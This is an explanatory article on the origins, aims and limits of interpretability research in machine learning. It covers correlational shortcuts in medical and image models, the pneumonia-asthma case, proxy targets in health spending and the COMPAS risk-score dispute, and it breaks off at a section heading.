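# Interpretability research: its origins in disputes over correlational machine learning models, its aims and its limits

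## Prediction, correlation and the wish to see inside models

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a model has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. A model here is a mathematical function whose internal numbers are adjusted by a training procedure until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule by which it sorts emails or reads X-rays, so people can have a working model and very little idea how it works. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, humans specify how models learn, but not what they learn. The field grew partly out of disputes over models that were accurate for reasons their users could not see or would not have accepted, and partly out of a curiosity about neural networks that goes back to the 1980s.

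### Learning from examples

Most models that make or inform decisions come from supervised learning. Developers collect examples, each of them a pair: an input $x$ (a scan, a loan application) and the correct output $y$ (tumour or no tumour, repaid or not repaid). They choose a family of functions $f(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction. Training is a search for the parameters that make the average penalty over the $N$ examples as small as possible:

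$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

A small loss on the training examples proves little, because a flexible enough function can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples back, the held-out test set, and measure the error on those. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra (records of the fragments into which their molecules break). The statistician Leo Breiman worked on the problem as a consultant and later described it in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). He randomly divided 30,000 compounds of known structure into two sets, built a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) on 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000. The tree was 95% accurate both on compounds with chlorine and on those without.

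Because the examples are divided at random, the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A good score is therefore evidence about further cases of the same kind, but not about cases at another hospital, in a later year, or once people have started to act on the predictions.

A low loss is not evidence about causes either, because any input that helps to predict $y$ lowers the loss, whether it causes $y$, results from $y$, or shares a cause with it. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of a forecaster who has no record of today's weather but knows whether the ground is wet. Wet ground is a useful predictor of tomorrow's weather, but wetting the ground with a hose will not bring rain, because today's weather influences both the wetness of the ground and tomorrow's weather. A factor that influences both an input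 and the outcome is called a confounder. A correlational model is one trained only to predict, with nothing in its training to separate causes from things that accompany them.

A model can rely on a misleading correlation and still do well on held-out data. In the magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton imagines a collection of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on the collection learns to label everything orange a basketball. It also does well on held-out photographs, because every orange object in those is a basketball too.

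### Neural networks and language models

A reader can at least see the questions in a short decision tree, but a neural network has no such list of readable questions. It is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results on. The weights are the parameters. The numbers that an inner layer produces while the network processes a particular input are that layer's activations.

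The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* is small by later standards but already hard to understand. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters over the photograph, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, replaces negative results with zero and keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. This produces 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers, or about 290,000 activations from one layer for one photograph. Further layers follow, and the last outputs a probability for each of 1,000 kinds of object. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 1.3 million labelled photographs, which took twelve days on a single graphics card. They could then inspect every weight, but the weights alone did not explain how the network recognised objects.

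A language model is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible next item in a text, usually a word or part of a word. Training it to do this requires no hand-made labels, because the text supplies the right answer. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of the sequence "ABABA", after which a trained model can predict "B". A B followed each earlier A, but a correct prediction does not show which computation inside the network used this pattern. Developers usually then train such models in other ways, for instance on people's ratings of their answers. A chat assistant is therefore no longer purely a predictor of text, but its activations are still just as hard to interpret.

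### Lipton's diagnosis

By 2016 many papers were calling their models interpretable, but few defined the word. Lipton (2016), in the workshop version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the reasons those papers gave and concluded that people demand interpretability when the formal objective of supervised learning, performance on a test set, differs from what matters in use. Computing an accuracy score requires only the predictions and the right answers, so someone who has the score and still wants an explanation must want something the score doesn't measure. For example, an employer may want a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a loss function.

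Lipton listed five reasons for wanting interpretable models. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, a good enough test score provides it and interpretability is unnecessary. A good score is not enough when people also care which cases the model gets wrong, or what effects its predictions will have, as when police departments use crime forecasts to send more officers to districts they already watch closely. Another reason is to learn about causes. Researchers fit predictive models to data hoping to learn about nature, and an interpretation might at least give them hypotheses to test by experiment.

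Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's medical example is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they had received more aggressive treatment. His financial example is the credit score, which borrowers can raise by requesting a higher credit limit while spending the same amount. This improves their debt ratio without changing their ability to repay. Informativeness matters when a model advises a human decision-maker. A doctor, for example, can do more with a suggested diagnosis if it comes with similar past cases. The last motive is fairness. Courts were already using predictions of reoffending, and accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race. New European rules also suggested that people should be able to contest automated decisions, and Lipton found almost nothing in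 the technical literature that would help them do so.

The mismatch explains why people ask for interpretability, but sometimes a better loss function would solve the problem instead, and Lipton put that first among the directions for future work. He also suspected that some demands for transparency were only a concession to institutions that disliked new methods. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) similarly argued that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness in the way people have formalised a problem. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, such as that in an estimate of a missile's position, which people can quantify and reason about. Machines that sort letters by postal code need no explanations, because engineers understand the problem well and have tested the solutions in practice.

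Lipton also drew a lasting distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which addresses the question "what else can the model tell me?" Post hoc methods are applied to a finished model, which may be quite unreadable.

A model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. A weaker sense requires only that each input and weight has a meaning of its own. An even weaker one requires only that people understand the training procedure, for instance by proving that it always arrives at a single solution. Lipton used these distinctions to argue against the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not. Nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, and even a single weight can be misleading. For example, the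 association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also record old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

Post hoc explanations include written justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, similar examples from the data, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. They leave the model unchanged, so they don't require giving up accuracy. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model computes. Lipton cites a system in which one model plays a game and a second, trained on human players' explanations, comments on the moves. The commentary may sound right but have little to do with why the first model chose its moves. People also give plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton points to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" and "originality"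 often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

The vocabulary caught on, but researchers did not come to agree on what "interpretable" means. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) still treats the formal conditions that make a model interpretable as an open question.

### The older quarrel between predicting and explaining

Breiman argued about many of the same questions fifteen years before Lipton, and he favored prediction. He divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of one assume that a fairly simple random process generated the data, fit its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the other treat the process as unknown and look for the function that predicts best on a test set. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, but Bradley Efron replied in the same journal that the prediction culture was a lot bigger than 2%, at least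 around Stanford. Breiman placed himself in the second culture, and in *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) connected this preference with Breiman's early consulting work.

Breiman complained that conclusions drawn from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, not necessarily nature's. An analyst looking for the best linear equation using five of 30 variables has about 140,000 candidates. Many may come within 1% of the lowest error, and each would lead to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Neural networks had the same problem. When he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He advised analysts to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why", which is close to a programme for post hoc explanation.

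Breiman tested a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, on records of 155 hepatitis patients. Guessing that everyone survived gave an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard interpretable method, reduced this to 17.4%, and the random forest reduced it to 12.3%. Breiman then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and counted how many more mistakes the forest made. Two variables stood out, neither of them among those the regression had ranked highest. They were highly correlated, and either could be used in place of the other. The procedure shows which variables help predict death from hepatitis, but it cannot show whether either has anything to do with causing it, and Efron asked in what sense they were "important" at all.

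David Cox, another of the statisticians who replied, accepted black boxes for jobs like short-term flood forecasting, where future cases resemble past ones. But he objected that much prediction concerns conditions that differ from those in the data. Estimating how many cancers a 10% cut in medical X-rays would prevent, for example, requires some understanding of the underlying process. His objection is close to the mismatch that Lipton described.

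Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, showed that the two aims can pull apart even when the analyst knows the right theory. The expected squared error of a prediction for a new case has three parts:

$$\text{error} = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f)$$

Prediction error has three sources: noise that no model can remove, bias from using the wrong form of model, and variance from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone testing a causal theory wants to minimize bias. Someone predicting wants to minimize the total error, and may do better by leaving out a real but weak cause if there are too few data to estimate its effect precisely. A false model can therefore predict better than the true one, so outperforming other models on a test set does not show that a model describes the world correctly.

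### Two lines of research

Work on decision models grew out of this statistical tradition. Molnar and colleagues trace it from the regressions of Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century to a boom around 2015, a few years after a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Meanwhile, other researchers were looking inside networks, in separate communities. By 2018, language researchers had a substantial literature on the inner states of their models and a popular workshop on the subject. In computer vision, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explaining a network by its internal computations, partly to distinguish the work from saliency maps. When Olah's circle turned to language models in 2021, their work attracted newcomers, many of them worried about catastrophic risk from AI, who published on blogs and forums. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe,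 language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old results. These lines of work have since partly converged. Mechanistic researchers have adopted the gradient-based scores from which they once distinguished their work, and many language researchers now use the label "mechanistic interpretability".

Researchers who looked inside networks had scientific and practical reasons unrelated to disputed loans or court decisions. Zeiler and Fergus called the lack of insight into why their networks worked "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint, and added that without it people could improve the designs only by trial and error. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared the study of single neurons to the first use of microscopes in biology. They wanted interpretability to be a natural science that studies networks as biology studies organisms, and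 makes claims that an experiment could refute. Anyone who understands a small part of a network, on this view, should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

The question of correlation still arose in this work. Zeiler and Fergus traced activations back to the pixels that produced them, and found one unit in the fifth layer that responded to the grass in the background of photographs, not to the objects in the foreground. They wondered whether the classifier was recognising objects or relying on their surroundings. To find out, they slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the output at each position. In the three examples they printed, the probability of the correct label fell sharply when the square covered the object. In one of these, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the network's most probable label was "tennis ball" when the square hid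 the dog's face but left the ball visible.

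## Correlations that predict well and mislead in use

### Confounders, shortcuts and proxies

Wet ground and orange basketballs mislead in different ways. Wet ground predicts rain because of a confounder, today's weather. The term describes how the data arose and does not imply that a model will fail. As long as nobody waters the lawn, a forecaster can rely on wet ground for years.

A shortcut is a correlation that works on the training and test data but fails under the conditions in which people use the model. The colour orange is a shortcut for the basketball classifier if its users also photograph pumpkins, but a useful cue if basketballs are the only orange things they photograph. Whether a correlation is a shortcut therefore depends on what the model is for, as well as on the model and its data.

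A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded one. An input can be a proxy, as when a postal code still carries information about race after developers delete race from the data. The target can also be a proxy. Developers who want to predict crime usually have arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A proxy does little harm if its errors are random, but it misleads if they fall mostly on one group.

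A single case can involve a confounder, a proxy and a shortcut. Suppose two hospitals put different metal markers on their X-rays, and one sees far more pneumonia. The hospital is a confounder because it influences both the look of the image and the chance that the patient has pneumonia. The marker is a proxy for the hospital. A model that relies on the marker is using a shortcut, which will fail at a third hospital that uses its own markers.

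### The pneumonia project

In the mid-1990s, a project based at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. The data came from 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The team trained its models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One of the models, a neural network, had about 600 weights, which is tiny by later standards, but it took a day to train.

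One of the other methods was a rule learner, a program that searches the data for if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule it produced, which predicts low risk if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. Rich Caruana, who had helped to train the neural network as a graduate student, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that one night the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

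The team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them urgently, often sending them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. The models' inputs included only findings from admission, not the treatment that followed.

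The paper by Ambrosino and colleagues does not include the asthma rule, and the story of its discovery comes from Caruana's later accounts. But the pattern itself is well supported, because Caruana, Lou and colleagues found it again in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) when they fitted a new model to data from the same 14,199 patients.

The project never used the neural network on patients. The rule learner had linked asthma to lower risk, so the network had almost certainly done the same, and a hospital that followed its predictions might have sent asthmatics home. The team knew several ways to fix this, such as deleting the asthma variable or retraining without asthmatics. It rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression,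 which had learned the same link between asthma and lower risk, because people could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

The usual account makes the resulting loss of accuracy seem clearer than it is. Caruana and colleagues compare models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They report 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one of the project's datasets, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. For those same patients, Cooper and colleagues measured the death rate among the people each model picked as likely survivors. The rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other, too close to rank the models reliably on a test set of that size.

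The 2015 model came from a family that adds up separate curves, one for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of death. A doctor can look at each curve $f_j$ and flatten or redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. The rule learner had not found these patterns, but Caruana believes the old neural network had learned some of them.

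These correlations are real, and for some purposes a model should use them. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to forecast deaths under the care patients actually get. Asthma is a sound predictor for the insurer, but it becomes a shortcut when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets that care.

### An invented triage example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 asthmatics arrive at a hospital with pneumonia. Under intensive care 5% of them die, and 20% would die if the hospital sent them home. Other pneumonia patients receive ordinary hospital care, and 10% of them die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly ranks asthmatics as less likely to die than the others. But if the hospital uses this ranking to choose whom to send home, it sends the asthmatics home first, and 200 of them die instead of 50.

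The model estimated one risk and the hospital needed another:

$$\text{risk for asthmatics under their usual care} = 0.05 \qquad \text{risk for asthmatics at home} = 0.20$$

Testing the model on held-out records cannot reveal the mistake, because every asthmatic in them had intensive care. A more accurate model would not correct it either, since it would only estimate the 5% more precisely.

If beds are scarce, the hospital needs to know how much a bed lowers each patient's risk of dying, and even the correct risk at home is not enough to work that out. Suppose 12% of the other patients would die at home. A hundred beds would then prevent 15 deaths if they went to asthmatics but only two if they went to the others. The hospital cannot get the reduction in risk from records of patients who all had beds.

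Asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk of death. This treatment is not a confounder of asthma and death, although people often describe it as one, because it does not influence whether someone has asthma. Asthma does confound estimates of the effect of intensive care, because it influences both the care patients receive and their risk of dying.

### X-rays from different hospitals

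In the triage example, the correlation breaks because people act on the prediction. A correlation can also break because the model is used in a different place. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai images showed patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The Mount Sinai labels also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

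A network trained to detect pneumonia on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on the Indiana images. The combined score can exceed the scores for both hospitals because AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. At these rates of disease, roughly three-quarters of the pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. A rule that ranked the images only by hospital scored 0.861.

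Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough alone to identify the hospital. This proves that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

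Zech and colleagues got better evidence by changing how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new images from them and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. A stronger link between hospital and disease thus raised the network's score on images from the two hospitals and lowered it on images from Indiana.

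The Indiana scores are imprecise, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Networks trained on just one of the two original hospitals did no better there, scoring 0.725 and 0.756, so the pooled network's drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is no sign that pooling made it worse at a new hospital. Pooling did make the internal test score far too optimistic. Testing on data from elsewhere exposed the problem and the controlled experiment explained it, and neither required looking inside the pneumonia network.

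DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar fault in systems for diagnosing COVID-19. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and the rest from another, so a model could use any difference between the collections to predict disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the team built a model typical of dozens of published ones, varied it, and audited hundreds of versions on thousands of X-rays. Accuracy fell on images from new sources. The team then used explanation methods to identify the shortcuts, and concluded that the models relied on confounding factors rather than signs of disease in the lungs.

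The models probably did little harm. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one did reach several hospitals, possibly only for research.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The standard example of a fault that people found by examining a model's individual decisions comes from a horse classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied two models trained on a public benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was an older kind of classifier that computes fixed statistics of an image's local patterns and weights them. The two did almost equally well on horses, scoring 81.60 and 80.45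 out of 100.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps, which divide a model's output among the pixels of the image. The deep network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers erased the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it did.

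*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the benchmark's makers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where many horse pictures had a watermark. Organisers and participants overlooked the watermark for years. The test photographs had the same watermarks as the training photographs, so the score did not reveal the problem.

The deep network also relied on a shortcut. It required square images, so the developers had filled the margins by repeating the pixels at the border. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue sky, which the network used as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they went through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object, and noticed it only after a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

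### Health spending and medical need

The fault can lie in what a model is trained to predict. In the 2019 paper *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial system that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The system was meant to find the people with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost, because insurers have good records of spending and sick people usually cost more to treat.

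The system did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to receive the same score. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

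Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault without needing to examine the model's internals, by comparing its scores with a different measure of need taken from medical records. When they trained their own models on the same inputs, Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted cost, and about 27% if it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

Anyone who had examined the workings of the commercial system would probably have found sensible medical reasons for high predicted costs. The developers made the error before training began, when they decided to treat cost as a measure of need.

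### Shortcuts in newer models

Training on far more data has not removed the problem. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is a practitioner's estimate, and it mainly concerns models trained on tables of patient records.

Large general-purpose models have shown a similar weakness on medical examinations. In 2025 Yu Gu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks that combine text and images. The models often chose the right answer even after the researchers removed the image, and trivial changes to the wording could make them switch answers. The wording of the question, the list of options or remembered material can therefore be enough to produce a correct answer, so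 a high score is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. This does not prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. The researchers again found the weakness by changing the inputs and observing the outputs.

### Whether the remedy is to look inside

*Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) lists the pneumonia case among examples of what can go wrong without interpretability. The case does not by itself show that people must be able to look inside models, although this is the usual inference from a model having learned a dangerous correlation. Nobody in the 1990s looked inside the neural network. The team read a different model trained on the same records and assumed that the network had learned the same thing. A simple table of death rates with and without asthma would also have shown the pattern.

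Still, someone would have had to think of making that table. A team can check each of 46 variables and, given time, all 1,035 pairs, but it cannot check every pattern of pixels in an X-ray.

In several of these cases, simpler checks were enough to reveal a problem. Testing on X-rays from another hospital did so for the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks, and comparison with a second measure of illness did so for the spending target. The horse tag's long survival shows that the benchmark's own test photographs were not enough, but horse photographs from a source without watermarks would probably have lowered the classifier's score. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the tag would probably have stayed hidden without heatmaps, but they go too far in taking its survival as clear evidence that observing a model's behaviour does not work. The heatmaps did add an explanation for the problem, which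 suggested what to fix.

Outside data would not have helped with asthma, because the pattern would appear wherever doctors treat asthmatics aggressively, and the original records already came from 78 hospitals. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors treat it by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. Such a network could pass a test at any hospital with treated patients but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need a diagnosis.

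A better target or better records would have only partly helped the pneumonia project. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have provided the ideal data, but they ruled it out as unethical. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients, including people treated at home. It also widened the target from death to include severe complications and some admissions to intensive care, which would catch some of the harm that a count of deaths misses. But doctors had still decided who went home, and they presumably kept the asthmatics they were worried about in hospital.

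The best argument for looking inside a model is that doing so can reveal faults nobody suspects. A test with outside data or altered inputs reveals a problem only if someone has chosen the right data or alteration. A readable model can show people something they would not have thought to test, as the asthma rule did. But a simpler model read in place of the one in use can miss faults. The rule learner never found the patterns for chest pain and lung disease. In a 2017 talk, Caruana asked what other bad patterns the neural network might have learned that the rule learner had missed, and the project had no way to find out.

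## Whether opaque models should decide important matters

The pneumonia team decided not to use its neural network on patients because nobody could tell what it had learned. Courts and hospitals have often accepted scores that nobody could explain to the people affected. Whether they should depends partly on why no explanation is available.

### Three kinds of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: a company or government may keep a model secret, the people who use it may lack the technical training to understand it, or it may be too complex for anyone to understand, including the engineers who built it. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, and teaching or clear documentation can make up for a lack of training. These measures don't help much when a network has millions of weights and even experts can't understand how it works.

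People often run these together when they call something a black box, and the best-known dispute about black boxes shows why that matters.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is commercial software, developed by Northpointe (now equivant), that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Defendants answer a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software combines their answers with their criminal records to produce a score from 1 to 10. By 2018 it had assessed more than a million offenders, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

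In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a prediction of reoffending.

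| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica pointed to the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe replied that the right test was the last row, where a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a federal probation journal, also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

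Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the figures are connected. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and PPV the share of flagged people who do reoffend. The score then correctly flags a fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. For every person it flags correctly, it flags $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the fraction who do not reoffend, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

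$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but $p$ is not, the false positive rates must differ. For example, if in both groups 60% of flagged people reoffend and the score misses 35% of reoffenders, then reoffending rates of 51% and 39% give false positive rates of 45% and 28%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions on scores that express a probability. The first, calibration, requires that people with a given score reoffend at that rate in each group, so that, for example, 30% of those who score 30% reoffend. The second requires that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions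 only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts every case perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if the situation is close to one of those exceptions.

The proof covers any way of assigning scores, including a judge's private estimates. Publishing the COMPAS formula or replacing it with a readable one would not have removed the conflict. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that an easily readable model using only the defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

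The unequal errors are still harmful despite the theorem. Chouldechova showed that if a high score brings a longer penalty, two groups' average penalties will differ even among people who would not have reoffended. The difference equals the extra penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the extra penalty were a year in jail, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. Somebody has to decide whether that is worse than a score that means different things for different groups, because statistics can't answer that question.

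The reoffending rates are also doubtful. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica assembled its data, which raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A deeper problem is that arrests and charges are only a proxy for crime, so a score can be perfectly calibrated to them and still overstate the crime committed by a heavily policed group.

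### Which opacity was at fault

Secrecy damaged the debate. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that Northpointe described the basics of its formula to the reporters but withheld the calculations. ProPublica therefore fitted its own regression to the scores and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. Readers could easily take this to mean that the software used race.

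Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct how COMPAS, a proprietary model that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, uses age. Documentation from its developer, Northpointe, describes a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. If the documentation is right, people with a single arrest and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age, and the bottom edge of a plot of scores against age should be a straight line. The edge is actually curved, with the general score falling by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 up to 50, and by 0.021 after that. Once Rudin and colleagues subtracted this curve, they no longer needed race to explain what remained.

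They admit that their reconstruction is a conjecture, because it assumes that the data include people with the lowest possible answers to questions nobody outside the company can see. They also say ProPublica's regression assumes a linear effect of age, but the published version sorts people into three age bands. Bands that wide still raise a similar worry, because if Black defendants are younger within each band, the estimated effect of race will include some of the effect of age. It is odd that anyone had to argue about this, since Northpointe could have answered the question quickly.

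Secrecy also makes mistakes in individual cases hard to catch. A team led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin found many people with long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a calculation error or a legitimate answer elsewhere in the questionnaire. Rudin later estimated that if clerks mistype 1% of the more than 130 entries, over half of all questionnaires will contain an error. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objects that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. The Rudin team's own table lists 26 questionnaire items and two ages as inputs to the general score. At the same error rate, about a quarter of scores would rest on at least one wrong entry, which is still a concern when the result may be a night or a year in jail.

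A lack of training played a smaller part. Among people rated high risk in ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men reoffended but only 47.5% of women, so a judge who reads "high risk" the same way for both will misjudge the women's risk. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. A page of plain instructions would help with both problems.

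COMPAS was opaque mainly because the company kept its weights secret, and complexity had little to do with it. Experts designed the model by hand, and its documentation suggests that anyone could follow it if the company released the weights. The case is a strong argument against using secret scores in court, but it is weak evidence about neural networks, even though people often cite it as if secret scores and neural networks were the same.

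### How little it takes to match the score

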